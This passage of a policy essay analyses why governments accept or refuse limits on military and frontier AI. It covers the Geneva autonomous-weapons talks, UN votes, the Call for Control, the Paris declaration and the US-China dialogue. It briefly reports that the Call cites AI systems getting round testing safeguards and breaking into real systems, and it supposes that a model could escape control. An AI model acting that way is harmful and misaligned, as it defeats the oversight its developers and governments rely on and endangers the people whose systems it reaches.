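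Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if others paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei was publicly calling for companies to pace development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had voiced support. Critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies. A company also risks little by supporting a limit that it does not expect anyone to impose. But these statements make it harder for a government to claim that its own industry would never accept one.

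Of the three obstacles, disagreement about risk is probably the hardest to remove. A government can bind its companies by law, and negotiators can revise a cap as algorithms improve, but neither helps if a major power sees no danger serious enough to justify a limit. Governments could wait for clearer evidence, but an agreement may be harder to verify by then. *The Closing Window* points out that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train new ones. They would also have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run such a model, which would take them into many more buildings and expose many more secrets.

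## Which limits on military and frontier AI governments have accepted

If governments refuse limits in proportion to what they would lose, they should have accepted limits on AI that took little from them and rejected limits that took a lot. They have had chances to do both, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 and in the promises that several groups of governments made about frontier AI between September and November 2026. Neither has produced a treaty that takes away an AI capability any government wants, as the argument from utility implies. But some governments have also refused limits that would have taken almost nothing from them, which is harder to explain by utility.

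### Autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They take place under the CCW, the framework that produced the laser protocol, where any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have exploited this most. A formal expert group replaced the informal meetings in 2017, and in 2019 the members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

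Austria and other supporters of a treaty then also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution but resolutions on such matters are not binding. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports that a 2023 resolution received 152 votes in favour. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to informal talks in New York the following year, according to Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution supporting controls, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.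 Voting for a resolution requires very little of a government, so these totals are poor evidence of what states would give up.

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed in Geneva on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards treaty talks. Three weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that on the last day the two delegations struck out passages that would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked states to consider ethics when using them, and required a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. They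 did this in a closed session with the UN's cameras off. Each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

The CCW's members met again on 16 November for a review conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee extended the timetable to 2028.

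In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal for legal rules was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected to both, and they were gone an hour and a half later. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

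Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter. He blames both powers in his headline, but the objections he reports from the last few hours came from Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a more favorable view from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

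### Who opposes a treaty, and the utility they cite

According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The usual argument for the weapons, as summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, is that they can react faster than people, make fewer errors and keep soldiers out of danger.

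Governments have tended to defend autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomy could help armies hit military targets more accurately and spare civilians. Russia argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

These claims may well be right, but they do not explain the deletions in September. A government that values autonomous weapons because they make fewer mistakes has little military reason to oppose a rule that they must be reliable. As 谭 points out, the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions like the deleted ones. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive revised within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. The American delegation was probably protecting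 the government's freedom to rewrite its own rules more than any weapon it already had. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers wanted the same kind of freedom when they recommended leaving the landmine ban.

In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, killed indiscriminately and could not be switched off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would have left nearly all useful autonomous weapons legal.

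The states that voted against the 2024 resolution or abstained fit the weak version of the utility claim quite well. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre records that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and that China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained. Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine ban, and Ukraine says it has suspended its participation. A state that wants mines because they work unattended has much the same reason to want drones that work unattended. Finland also left the landmine ban, but it neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

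### Two predictions checked

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that the campaigners were copying methods that suited the earlier weapons but would probably fail against autonomous ones. A mine is an object that a treaty can define and a photographer can show beside its victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often just by changing the software. Armed forces also expected autonomy to be much more useful than mines or blinding lasers.

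Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to demand human control over attacks instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They thought the campaign relied too much on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Better machines might disprove that claim, so they thought an appeal to human dignity would last longer. They also questioned whether the CCW was the right place to seek a treaty.

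Supporters have since taken much of the advice about content. The requirement that a person review targets was a rule about human control and would have applied to any weapon with the function. This approach attracted a large majority but did not persuade the main opponents, which suggests that the campaign's message was not the chief obstacle. Nobody has really tested the advice about the forum, because supporters used the General Assembly for discussion and kept the formal talks in the CCW. The laser protocol came out of the CCW, but only after the United States changed its position.

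Sean Watts, whose six criteria appeared earlier, applied them to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons: Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant?* (2016). He expected the weapons to resist regulation, and for ten years they have. This was a fairly safe forecast, because several major powers were already sceptical of a treaty in 2016. Anyone who thought autonomy too hard to define or verify would have predicted the same result without considering the weapons' effectiveness.

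States have resisted limits slightly more than Watts's earlier work would suggest. He had found that states sometimes accept rules on how to use a weapon that they refuse to ban, yet in September the United States and Russia removed such a rule. Wide deployment, one of the obstacles he identified, has hardly begun. According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts but are not widely used. If Watts is right that deployment hardens resistance, two more years of talks will make binding rules less likely.

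### Cheap limits that met refusal

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes two other resolutions that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved in November 2025, one on military AI in general and one on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The general one asked states to address the risks and arranged a three-day meeting about them. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voting against, according to the United Nations. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

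The nuclear resolution asked nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of their weapons, which probably requires them to give up less than any other proposed limit on AI. The committee approved it by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against this resolution too, though Joe Biden had affirmed the same principle with Xi Jinping in 2024.

Utility can hardly be the whole explanation, since a three-day meeting does not require any state to give up weapons. The American delegation said that the general resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", so it was objecting to what might come later. The utility claim becomes very hard to test if its defenders count that fear, which may be sincere, among the disadvantages of renunciation. Even talks would then be a disadvantage because they might end in a treaty, and the claim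 would predict that states will refuse everything.

Europeans have doubts about the UN's role too. On 25 November 2026, another UN committee approved a draft on governing the non-military uses of AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*).

### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

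The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September. The names of Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of signatories. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They justify it by pointing to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems, and they make three requests:

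1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

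The request for an institution is the most ambitious, because any real limit on frontier AI would need thresholds and verification. But the signatories do not name a threshold, say what states should do once they have convened, or ask anyone to stop training models.

Besides Norway and Finland, the signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just said he wanted to broker a global agreement himself during Britain's coming G20 presidency, which may be why he did not sign.

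France took the lead in November with the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories on 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and four research or campaign groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

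Signatories of the Paris declaration promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promise to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and set up a public store of testing methods. Finally, they commit to strict compliance, under independent evaluation, with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment requires little of a company whose government sets weak standards.

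Neither the United States nor China has signed the Call or the declaration. Two leading American developers have therefore accepted, at least on paper, commitments that their own government has not.

### What the United States and China agreed with each other

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling serious AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the two governments agreed to use that term for AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are only about machines that surpass people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that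 both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

The channel sets no limits, but it could prevent retaliation after an accident. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might mistake it for an attack unless Washington quickly explained. Washington and Moscow set up their "hotline" in June 1963 for a similar purpose. Within two months they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

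Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length but no Chinese official. Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that it meant "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

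The narrower promise gives up almost nothing of military use, because hardly any general wants a machine to start a war. The broader one might require a person to approve every target a drone attacks, which is close to what American diplomats were resisting in Geneva that same week. Trump and Xi seem much more likely to have had the narrower promise in mind. Bessent also said in the interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China, and that the agreement had nothing to do with that competition.

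### Which promises bind, and what they cost

| Promise | Who made it | Force | Likely cost to those who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To work on an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 | The CCW's members | Sets up talks; limits no weapon | Very low, since each member keeps a veto |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | Political only | Low for governments with no frontier developer |
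| Paris declaration | Six governments, ten companies, four other groups | Political only | Low for governments; testing and disclosure for companies |
| US–China incident channel | The United States and China | Sets up communication; limits no AI | Low, apart from some awkward admissions |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Political only | Low for major operations, higher for single drone strikes |

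One would expect this pattern if the argument from utility is right, but also at the start of almost any negotiation. Governments usually make political statements before treaties, and they made many about landmines before 1997. Those statements soon led to a treaty among willing states, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than twice as long as the whole landmine campaign.

Some binding rules on AI exist, but they exclude military uses. The United States signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI in 2024, but the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems.

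### Finland's two positions

Stubb urged the world to control frontier AI in the same year that Finland left the landmine ban. In *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, Zaghloul (2026) describes an odd coincidence in October, when an army officer announced plans to buy a million mines nine days before Stubb and Støre met online with leaders from 29 countries to discuss how to keep frontier models under human control.

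Zaghloul argues that both policies come from the same view of security. Stubb defended leaving the mine ban by pointing out that Russia had never joined. A state can consistently refuse to be bound alone and still ask for a rule that binds everyone. The Call asks for roughly that, urging UN members to consider an institution with verification powers. In the model's terms, *g* (what a state gains if its rivals also hold back) was close to zero for Finland under the mine ban, but would be large under a limit on AI that the United States and China both accepted.

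Self-interest could also explain Finland's position equally well. Finland wants to keep mines because it needs them, but it has no leading frontier AI developer, so a limit on frontier AI would take little from it and a great deal from others. Finland would have signed the Call under either explanation, so its signature alone does not show which is right. Norway provides some evidence, though limited, that a government can want common control of AI without demanding reciprocity on mines. It leads the AI initiative and has stayed in the mine ban although Russia is outside it.

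The positions don't conflict, but Finland's reason for leaving the mine ban is awkward for its AI diplomacy because the largest developers can use it too. An American official could say that the United States should not accept a limit while China stays outside, a Chinese official could say the same about the United States, and Stubb could hardly object to either. Finland's reasoning supports an agreement that both powers enter together, but gives neither a reason to go first.

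After Finland decided to leave the mine ban, it had to give six months' notice and then find a factory to make mines. A state that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run the day its withdrawal took effect. The same notice period would therefore give the other parties to an AI agreement much less protection than it gives parties to the mine ban.

### What a coalition could do without the leading developers

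The Mine Ban Treaty has achieved a good deal without the United States, Russia or China, since its parties have destroyed more mines than the states outside the treaty are thought to hold. Mines also hurt people mainly where armies lay them, so each government that gives them up makes its own territory safer, whatever other governments do.

Frontier AI is different in both respects, because a few companies in two countries build most of the strongest models, and a system that escaped control in one country could do harm in every country. Suppose the United States and China account for 9 percentage points of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and all other countries account for 1. If all the other countries stopped, the risk would fall to 9 per cent at best, and by less if their researchers moved to American or Chinese companies. A coalition of states that don't build frontier AI has almost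 nothing to give up, so its value depends on how much it can influence the states that do.

A coalition treaty on autonomous weapons would be closer to the mine ban. The hundred or so states that want binding rules could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Canada and its partners did over mines, and Løvold thinks they will now have to find another forum. Drones are cheap enough that many of these states could one day buy autonomous ones, so a treaty would remove some future users. It would probably do little for a state facing Russia, and the abstentions of 2024 suggest that several such states would hesitate to join.

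For frontier AI, access to markets is the coalition's most obvious source of influence. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere than to maintain several versions of a product. But they can also withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Rules on sales also don't cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only in its own research or supplies to its country's armed forces, without selling anything in Europe.

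Supply chains offer stronger influence, but it is harder to use. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Call, and in principle they could refuse to supply or service machines for any chipmaker whose customers ignored a limit. But the machines contain American parts, and the United States has already used its influence over the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China. Both countries also rely on American protection against Russia, and would presumably not risk that protection for a rule that Washington rejects. If the United States and China reached an agreement, however, the same suppliers could help enforce it against everyone else.

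Work on standards requires less of everyone and has already begun. If the Paris signatories develop reliable tests and a common format for reporting incidents, American and Chinese negotiators could adopt them without first arguing for years about how to measure a model. The developers that signed will also have some practice at letting outsiders examine their models. The value of this work depends heavily on how much access they allow, and a company can easily publish results in a standard format while leaving out the most worrying ones.
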